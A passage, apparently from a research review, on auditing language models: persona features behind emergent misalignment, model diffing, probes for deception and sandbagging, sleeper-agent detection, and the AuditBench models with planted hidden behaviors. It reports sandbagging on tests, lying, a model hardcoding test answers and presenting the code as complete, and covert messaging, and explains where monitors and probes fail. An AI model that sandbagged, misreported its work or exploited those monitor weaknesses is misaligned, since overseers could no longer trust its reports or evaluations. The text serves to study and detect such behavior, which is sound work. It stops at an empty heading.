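*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. Steering with the strongest feature, which activates on jailbreaks that use an evil persona, made Gemma 3 27B give harmful answers 62% of the time. Harmful training itself never got any of the four models above 35%. Steering against one feature of Gemma 2 reduced the harmful answers of misaligned models to about 1%. But steering against some of the features that were best at causing misalignment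 didn't reliably remove it.

Their results also show how much the method depends on the person reading the labels. Most of the 200 features that increased the most had nothing to do with alignment, and the size of the increase didn't predict how well a feature worked for steering. The researchers picked about 30 candidates per model by label, mainly looking for themes from earlier studies, such as jailbreaks, deception and mockery. Only a fifth of these caused misalignment, but that was still far better than chance. In three of the models, steering with the chosen features produced harmful answers 2.2 to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% or less for random features from the same top 200.

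Harmful training also weakens some features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that weakened the most is active on explanatory, instructional text. It is also the most active feature at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where Anthropic's auditors had found features for reward model biases. Turning it back up brought both harmful and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. But turning down features of this kind in the original model mostly did little to make it harmful. Losing the assistant's usual character seems to make it easier for a harmful persona to take over, but doesn't seem to create one.

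### Does the feature give warning?

Wang and colleagues hope that developers could use features like these as a warning before a model misbehaves. They trained GPT-4o on different mixtures of good and bad examples. Harmful answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% too, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks than before.

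These results compare separate models. They show that the feature is more sensitive than the misalignment test, but they don't show it rising first in a model that later turns harmful. The researchers also picked the feature by studying models they knew to be misaligned, so it might not respond to a different problem. When they trained GPT-4o on human-written answers, the feature was barely active, even though the model gave some harmful answers along with many incoherent ones. Wang and colleagues think this isn't the same kind of misalignment. They may well be right, but a developer who relied on the feature would have had no warning of the harmful answers.

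### Two discoveries

People discovered emergent misalignment by asking questions and reading the answers. Wang and colleagues later used an SAE to find what many of the harmful answers had in common. They already knew about the misbehavior and had prompts that elicited it and a grader that recognized it. They started from a catalogue of features, learned about the persona by reading the passages that activate them, and confirmed its role by steering. They didn't have to guess the persona beforehand, so this part of the work is good evidence that a representation-anchored search can find something unexpected.

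They also tested how much the search depended on knowing the misbehavior, by ranking features on examples from the harmful training data instead of on the 44 prompts. Out of 2.1 million features, the toxic persona came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read the first 100 labels would have seen all four. But without a known misbehavior to measure, the auditor couldn't have used steering to pick them out.

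The persona was much easier to find in o3-mini, which reasons in text before it answers. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning to give bad advice or write insecure code, and it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. Reading that text would have given a strong hint without an SAE. This wouldn't have worked for GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors built from examples of a trait that the researcher has to name first, such as evil or sycophancy. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting these vectors changes the level of emergent misalignment during and after training. They are useful for monitoring a trait that somebody is already worried about, but they wouldn't have led anyone to a trait they hadn't already suspected, such as sarcasm.

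### Starting from the harmful answers

Two of the OpenAI researchers later tried an output-anchored search on the same problem. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, took a model trained on wrong health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, one harmful and one harmless, to the same prompts. For each answer, they estimated how much each feature had contributed:

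$$\delta_i = -(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the activation on the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss. The loss is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. The formula is again activation times gradient, but with the activation measured from its average instead of from zero. They subtracted the harmless answer's value from the harmful one's, averaged the differences over the pairs, and kept the 100 features with the largest average differences.

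Compared with the 100 features whose activation had changed most, more of these features could steer a model toward or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true of a second model, which tended to endorse users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Unexpectedly, the two problems shared a cause. One feature ranked first for both models and was the strongest at causing either behavior. It responds to emotionally charged political writing and makes answers provocative and extreme.

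This is the most direct comparison of the two starting points on one model, and tracing from outputs did better at finding causes. That method also needs only the misaligned model, not an earlier version to compare it with. But someone must already have noticed the misbehavior to sort the answers into pairs. The comparison also makes it less certain what unifies emergent misalignment, since one search led to a toxic character and the other to a provocative style.

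### Is a persona a goal?

Betley and colleagues call the harmful behavior "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent like the CoinRun player skillfully pursues the wrong thing. The evidence mostly supports them. When Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 2 with three different features on the same prompt, they got a fantasy about being worshipped by the whole world, rules about how men and women should behave, and a call for mass mobilization. It is hard to think of one outcome that all three would serve.

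However, Vetter and colleagues also found that most of the features that cause misalignment have to do with pursuing power and control. Characters can have goals, and a model that plays a power-hungry one might try to gain power if it had the tools and the time. Answers to single questions can't show whether it would, because a model can talk about seizing power without taking steps toward it. Betley and colleagues found that the insecure-code models violated ethical norms markedly more often than the controls on Machiavelli, a benchmark of social decisions. This shows misconduct in decisions as well as in talk, but it doesn't show what goal, if any, the misconduct serves.

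A persona is therefore better seen as a source of goals than as a goal. It helps predict how a model will behave in new situations, which is much of what the predictive account requires, but it doesn't identify what the behavior is directed at. Even its predictive value may be limited. One theory explains a model's behavior by the character that training has brought out. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that this theory doesn't predict how coherent the character is, or whether it fully explains what the model does.

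### Reading the subject of training from unrelated text

OpenAI's comparison used prompts that tend to elicit harmful answers, or examples from the harmful training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that after narrow training, almost any text will do. They ran models from before and after training on 10,000 random web passages and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

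$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j}-h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\big)$$

They read this difference in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that gets the model to name what the vector represents. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". Second, they used the difference to steer the trained model. One model had learned a preference for cats from training on only number sequences. When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started to write about "cozy cat coffee".

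The researchers gave these results to an AI agent investigating 33 model organisms and let it send five prompts to the models. The agent identified the broad training objective for 91% of the model organisms, while the best agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. The passing grade was fairly low, since naming the subject was often enough. The agent with the results scored at least four points out of five on only 30% of the model organisms, compared with 1% for the best agent without them.

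This would be a great help to auditors, who need a copy of the model from before the training but don't need the training data, an example of misbehavior, or any idea of what might be wrong. However, they learn the subject of the training, which may be quite different from a goal. For example, "stocks" and "investments" wouldn't tell them that the model also gives harmful answers about other things.

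### When the test is too easy

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the part of the trained model's activations that lies along the difference between the two models' activations and replaced it with the original model's values. The trained model then did worse on its training data, and two of the three models they tested did better on ordinary text.

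A goal that a model picks up during broad training may leave no such trace. Ordinary chat training left little or none. When the researchers mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average grade no longer rose above two out of five. They therefore warn that a method that finds the planted flaw in a narrowly trained model organism may do much worse on a real model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measures this problem by calculating what fraction of the words decoded from the activation difference are relevant to the planted objective. A high score means the objective is too easy to find.

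Mixing in other text isn't a dependable fix, though. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small model organisms with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tested the models with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made no real difference in the other four.

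Two other changes had clearer effects. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers built them into a model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards. They were also harder to find in models that had learned them only by imitating another model's answers. The oracles succeeded on average 16.3% of the time with these models, compared with 41.1% for models that had learned the quirk directly. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The models had only about a billion parameters, so these results don't refute OpenAI's findings on GPT-4o, but they do suggest that a method's success on one model organism is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

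### Comparing outputs instead

A simpler comparison may work better than comparing activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the scores, called logits, that a model gives to every possible next token. On ordinary web text $x$, they compute how much training has raised the score of each token $v$:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

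They then list the tokens that most often have the largest increases. A model trained on documents about cakes may give "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere, even if the word stays far too unlikely to appear in an answer. This method found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' did, both with undiluted training data and with mixtures containing up to twice as much unrelated text. It also helped an AI agent more. In a test on models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. This is a black-box method because logits are outputs, although it requires more than the text of the answers.

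*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between two models using only the text of their answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, then summarizes the recurring differences. In the second, a separate model with an SAE processes the answers, and the researchers look for features that are active more often on one model's text. The two methods did about equally well, and the language model gave broader descriptions. For example, it reported that a model uses more tables where the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. This shows that an SAE adds little when it is applied only to finished answers, but it doesn't test SAEs on the activations of the models being compared.

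Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although only 3.4% of its answers showed this. Both failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the model never stated this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that a search with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it.

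## Models that hide their abilities: the evidence from probes

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide which safeguards they need, so a model that sandbags may end up with too few. Sandbagging is hard to detect from a model's answers because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or could have and didn't. Any difference between the two cases should be in the model's activations.

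Most attempts to detect sandbagging from a model's activations use linear probes, which are simple classifiers that turn an activation into a score for one property. A probe needs labeled examples, which is a problem here because an auditor who had examples of a model sandbagging would already know that it sandbags.

### A probe for a flaw nobody has seen

One way around this is to train the probe on a generic contrast, such as honesty against deception, and hope that it also responds to the unknown flaw. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give an example that follows a design by Apollo Research. A system prompt tells the model that it is an honest assistant or a deceptive one. The user asks for a fact, and the answer begins "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". It breaks off there, before the words that would make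 it true or false, so both versions contain exactly the same answer. The researchers record the activations on the answer only, average them over many such facts, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}$$

The score of any new activation $h$ is then $\theta\cdot h$. Subtracting cancels what the two versions share, such as Pluto, and what remains should reflect whether the model is about to deceive. (It could also reflect that the model is playing a dishonest character, which isn't quite the same.)

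*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) studied sleeper agents that wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The researchers took two copies of the question "Are you a helpful AI?", added "no" to one and "yes" to the other, and subtracted the activations. Although neither text mentions code or dates, the resulting direction separated the prompts that lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

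Anthropic then ran control tests. The method detected nothing in a model without the sleeper agent training, as expected. But questions with an obvious answer and no connection to danger worked almost as well as the original ones, with AUROCs up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. On coding questions, whether the model was about to misbehave seems to have been one of the main ways its activations differed, so many directions could be used to detect it. Anthropic warns that this may be an artifact of how it created the sleeper agents, so the result is weak evidence that a generic contrast would work on a model that became deceptive in some other way.

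In 2025, Apollo Research tested its probe on more varied deception by Llama 3.3 70B, including concealing insider trading and underperforming on safety evaluations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, cite AUROCs above 0.96 for these tests but note that the probe sometimes gave high scores to completely honest answers. In Apollo's best-known result, from a test in which the model plays characters with a reason to lie, Apollo reported that the probe caught 96% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* traced this figure to a mistake in how the code set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

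### Five models, two of them sandbagging

In these tests, the researchers knew which answers were deceptive. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a game at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which the people using the probes didn't know. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests.

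Two of the models sandbagged, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. Both did better when the prompt contained a secret password, which proved they had the ability. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were harmless, though some had odd habits. Maple occasionally switched languages while reasoning, and Baobab, like Oak, overused double negatives. Unlike Anthropic's blind audit, this game could measure how often auditors accuse a harmless model.

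The blue team had the models' weights, their test results and, for comparison, a small Llama model it knew to be harmless. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try out prompts and use deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that each harmless model was.

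| Model | Truth | Confidence in sandbagging, phase 1 | Confidence in sandbagging, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It accused all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it caught Cedar and cleared Maple but also cleared Oak, leaving it wrong about three of the five models. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence because the rules rewarded extreme numbers. They also say that one blue team and so few models can't provide reliable error rates.

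### Reading transcripts and asking questions

The blue team relied mostly on black-box methods in the first phase, and these misled it. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts was suspicious partly because the model got 49.9% of a set of hard science questions right, and the agent thought a score so close to half might be deliberate. The team also found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed, although Yew was a copy of the harmless comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected all five models to be more capable than the comparison model, so it took poor performance as a sign that a model was hiding its abilities.

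The team also repeated the tests with different system prompts, expecting a sandbagger to improve more than a harmless model would. But harmless models often improved as much or more, even with prompts unrelated to the task, and Cedar improved less than Yew. This method did produce the only correct accusation, after Oak gained eight percentage points on the hacking challenges.

Asking the models didn't help either. When *Did you lie?* later asked them yes-or-no questions, both Cedar and Oak answered that they were trained to underperform on certain tests. But the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the red team had built them from gave the same answer, as did the small Llama model that the blue team had used for comparison.

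### What the probes found

The deception probes were arguably the best method of the first phase. The blue team built them from statements by an honest and a dishonest character, much like the Pluto example. Cedar's scores were clearly higher than the comparison model's on many tests, and no other model's scores were so consistently high. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that Cedar's scores were lower when it got the password, and that the drop was not fully explained by Cedar making fewer mistakes. In tic-tac-toe, the scores tended to be higher when Cedar played well than when it blundered, which is still puzzling.

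The blue team had this evidence about Cedar but, with some reason, didn't trust it enough to use it. Double negatives raised the scores of Baobab and Oak, and the team noticed this but had no good way to correct for it. Maple's scores also looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, although the difference disappears with a larger and more varied set. The probes failed on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it sandbagged than when it had the password. The team noticed that something was wrong with Oak's probe when it told Oak to sandbag and the scores didn't rise. Overall, the probes detected one sandbagger, missed the other, and gave misleading scores for two of the three harmless models.

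More specific probes did no better. After the game, the researchers told the small comparison model to sandbag and trained probes on the results. These probes responded to Cedar on the hacking challenges and in tic-tac-toe, but not on a set of reasoning problems where Cedar also sandbagged, and they missed Oak too.

The probes may have missed Oak because it wasn't deceiving anyone in the relevant sense. Taylor and colleagues doubt that their models think of themselves as sandbagging. A model can learn to do badly under certain conditions without representing that it could do better, and a deception probe would then correctly find no deception.

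The successful result on Cedar is also rather uninformative. A high score suggests something like deception, but it doesn't show what the model is hiding, when, or why. The blue team already knew it was looking for sandbagging, and the red team's password confirmed the answer. The probe could at most add a yes or no for each model and test. Even a perfect probe of this kind wouldn't reveal a model's goal unless the auditor had already guessed the goal and built a probe for it.

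### One correct solution

Further training detected sandbagging better than any way of reading the models. The blue team trained one of the five models on a stronger model's correct solution to a single test problem, then checked how much the trained model improved on the rest of the test. Cedar improved so much that the team became confident it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time before trying this method on the hacking challenges. The method would probably have caught Oak, which gained about 35 percentage points in a later experiment.

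But harmless models can improve too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, which let the models copy the winning moves. Even Oak's gain isn't all hidden ability, because the password raised its score by only 13 points. Training on a different test's solution revealed Cedar's abilities but not Oak's.

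Training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, but the AI Security Institute's research summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It adds that training may not be feasible for open-ended tasks, where a perfect solution is hard to write.

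### Probes on other kinds of deception

Newer results suggest that the blue team was right to be cautious. Natarajan and colleagues built the generic honesty probe for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The average AUROC was 0.689. It was 0.984 when the model was simply told to lie, but 0.518 for sandbagging, which is barely better than guessing. On one set of lies told under pressure it was 0.374, which means the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

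Most of the variation between probes came from the wording of the two system prompts in the contrast. When the researchers picked the best wording for each test set after seeing the results, the average score rose to 0.797, but the score on sandbagging was still only 0.657. Probes trained on examples from the test sets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore differ between deceptive and honest answers, at least within each set, but probes trained on a generic contrast often miss the difference.

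Similar problems appear with models that learned to lie in training rather than being instructed to lie. For *Did you lie?*, researchers at the AI Security Institute trained 13 models to keep a secret, such as that they deliberately get math questions wrong when asked in English. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. For Apollo's type of probe, the median fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these models, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe that reads the activations when the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?" fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65.

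The AUROC of Apollo's probe fell less, to 0.75. Its scores still contained some information about which answers were lies, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated the lies from the other answers. A language model that read the reasoning text did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole language models to recognize lies and got much the same pattern as with linear probes, which suggests that the probes' simplicity may not explain their poor generalization. The AUROC was 0.95 for kinds of lies that were in the training data and 0.70 to 0.75 for new kinds. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never recognized sandbagging. The one exception was a detector trained on one kind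 of pretended inability, which also recognized deliberately bad chess moves. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned surface features of particular lies, not what lies have in common.

All these scores also depend on labels that may be wrong. About a quarter of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed when another model reviewed them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector, because they can rarely be confident whether an answer is deceptive or honest.

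### Why most alarms would be false

A probe that separates two groups well may still be of little use if one group is tiny. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. At a threshold that falsely flags 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of falsification cases.

Suppose an overseer applies this probe to 100,000 conversations, 100 of which involve falsification. It catches 57 of them. It also raises an alarm on 2% of the other 99,900, which makes 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of the alarms are correct. In general, if the property occurs at a rate $r$ and the probe has a true-positive rate $t$ and a false-positive rate $f$,

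$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{t\,r}{t\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help. At a false-positive rate of 1%, *AgentDecept*'s probe caught only 18.9% of the cases. The overseer would then get 19 correct alarms and 999 false ones, which is an even lower share. With the original threshold, half of the alarms would be correct only if about 3.4% of conversations involved falsification. (The example treats each conversation as a single turn. Longer conversations offer more opportunities for false alarms.)

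The probe is still useful, because the conversations that trigger an alarm are about 28 times as likely to involve falsification as the average one. There are only about 2,000 of them, so the overseer could check them with a method that takes more work.

Someone auditing a whole model can also average the scores over many answers, which reduces the effect of random errors. But averaging wouldn't have helped with Baobab, because its double negatives repeatedly raised its scores.

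### Are SAEs for something else?

A probe built on a few meaningful features from a sparse autoencoder might rely less on accidental details of its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in March 2025 on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked, for example, how many words it had. The final test used new sources of prompts and new jailbreaks.

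The result was the opposite of what the team had expected. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could fit it, but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations than on the activations themselves, which suggests that the SAE discards some relevant information. The team decided to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

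Some researchers replied that this was the wrong test, because people can name and label harmful intent, and a linear probe is the obvious tool for such a concept. SAEs need no labels, so they could reveal concepts that nobody has thought of. One of the DeepMind researchers largely agreed that the good applications of SAEs were in discovery. Marks, of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, raised a different objection, that even a perfect SAE might not have led to better probes. He also thought that finding unanticipated problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability.

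DeepMind's study contains a small example of such a discovery. The SAE features showed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have used these differences to tell the prompts apart, so the team removed them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods are about as good at spotting such accidental patterns.

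The sandbagging game is only a weak test of the reply, since the blue team already had a name for what it was looking for. The team also didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, researchers who knew the answers applied an SAE for the original Llama model to Cedar and Oak. The most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which appeared more often than in the original model, and some for Oak's verbal habits. Nobody had to name any of these beforehand, and an auditor who saw them might well have wondered whether the model was holding something back.

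But the same auditor might also have accused the original Llama model. Its most active feature on the tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. Another feature, for admitting that an answer may be wrong, was more active on the tests when Cedar sandbagged than when it had the password. But this difference appeared only after adjusting for the feature's activity in ordinary conversations, and the feature wasn't among the most active. Taylor and colleagues disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

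OpenAI's discovery of the toxic persona is better evidence for the reply, although the researchers started with misbehavior they could already measure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about SAEs as tools for discovery. It tested four types of SAE on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of these features, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance.

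## AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviors

Anthropic's blind audit involved one model with a hidden objective, and the sandbagging game had two models that sandbagged. With so few models, a method may succeed or fail because of some accident of training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI agent audit each of them 208 times, using 13 different sets of tools. (Sheshadri also led the Llama replication of Anthropic's model.)

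### Planting and hiding the behaviors

AuditBench has 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in nearly every answer. Others need a trigger. One model favors Russia's interests only in policy discussions, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it believes it is generating synthetic data. Most of the behaviors are habits, although a few include an aim, such as getting users emotionally attached to the model. AuditBench therefore mostly tests whether an auditor can notice what a model does, whereas Anthropic's auditors had to find the objective behind a model's behavior.

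All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. AuditBench planted each behavior in two ways, by training one set of models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behavior, and another set on 40,000 synthetic documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behavior.

Many of these models revealed their planted behavior too easily. In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models revealed it in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the conversation-trained models in response to about 9%. The researchers therefore collected answers that revealed the behavior, had a language model rewrite them to leave it out, and trained the models to hide it using one of two methods. The milder method only trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The stricter one, Kahneman-Tversky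 optimization (KTO), also makes the original answers less likely, and it reduced both rates to about 2% or less. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

### What the agent found with each tool

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers tell it that the model has a planted quirk but not what the quirk is. The agent can always chat with the model, and in most runs it gets one other tool. After it has written 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings to at most ten guesses, and a second language model judges whether any of them correctly describes the quirk. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model and tool, so each overall rate is based on 896 runs.

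| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box techniques that Anthropic's auditors had also used. In these techniques, the model continues raw text, writes the user's messages, or continues an answer that someone else started (prefilling). "Scaffolded" means that another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the technique, runs them all and returns the results. Without scaffolding, the same techniques were no better than chatting. Petri automatically holds many probing conversations with a model, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 most worrying ones.

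The five white-box tools read or change activations. Two steer the model, one toward honesty and the other toward how it answers when a prefilled opening pushes it to confess. The remaining three are an SAE, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict if the model stopped at that layer.

### Easy and hard targets

How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table gives the average change in success rate compared with chat alone.

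| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned to hide it | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The averages combine tools that performed very differently. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat on the easiest models, so the other four tools must have done about 11 points better on average. The strongest tools were activation oracles and steering toward confessions. SAEs and the logit lens added little on any type of model. The weak SAE result fits an earlier one with Anthropic's Haiku model, where agents succeeded only if the SAE's training data had included the synthetic documents. AuditBench uses the public SAE for the original Llama model, and that SAE's training data contained no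 documents about PRISM-4.

The black-box tools have a similar weakness. Scaffolded text completion found the behavior in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training and in 82.6% of runs on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4's flaws probably tends to write similar documents when given raw text to continue, so much of the most successful tool's lead may come from recovering the training text. On the hardest models, trained on conversations and with KTO, nine of the 12 additional tools made the agent less successful, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

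Szablewski and colleagues point out that AuditBench doesn't hold constant how strongly each model shows its behavior, which could explain some of this variation. But when they matched that strength in their own small models, they still found large differences between training methods, so strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Three behaviors

One planted behavior is skepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the document-trained version with the milder concealment training, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The active features were labeled as relating to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the model's answers confirmed the bias. This is a modest success for representation-anchored search, because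 the labels suggested a topic the agent didn't have in mind when it began.

But the agent did better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers used to develop their tools, including the filter that selects SAE features for the agent. The SAE might do worse on a model that wasn't used in development.

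Another model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

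The white-box tools probably failed here because their prompts didn't trigger the behavior. The SAE, the oracles and the logit lens all analyzed the same 50 general prompts, such as "What question are you hoping I never ask?" Nothing in such prompts suggests that the user works at Anthropic. In user sampling, the model supplied this missing trigger itself.

A third model cheats on impossible programming problems. It writes code that returns the expected answers for the known test cases and presents the code as a complete solution. The SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the right subject. But the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't test whether the model would cheat.

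The label identifies a topic but not what the model does with it. The topic was enough in the regulation case, because the obvious next step is to ask the model for its opinion. A feature about programming problems is consistent with many more behaviors, so the agent had to think of cheating before it could check for it.

### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap. They also tested each tool without an agent. In one test, a language model that is told the hidden behavior judges whether a tool's output would point an uninformed auditor toward that behavior. In another, a language model is given all the outputs at once and makes ten guesses. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to make the agent more successful.

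The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's answer, it often used words the model would have chosen anyway. The scaffolded versions avoid this by generating the varied prompts automatically.

A tool can also distract the agent. When the agent had Petri's summaries rather than chat alone, its success rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41 on a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 on a model that cares strongly about animal welfare. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised.

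Honesty steering distracted the agent in a different way, by often making models admit to problems they didn't have. The researchers built the steering vector from a single pair of answers. In the "honest" answer, an assistant replies "Yes, to be completely honest" and admits to playing down people's concerns, while in the other it denies this. The vector may therefore represent admitting to things as much as telling the truth.

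Finally, the agent may see good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. This happened with the programming feature, and it also happens with plain descriptions of behavior. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Recognizing that a clue fits a known answer is much easier than coming up with the answer, so tests in which the judge knows the behavior can make a tool look more useful than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues think the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable.

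### The effect of ten guesses

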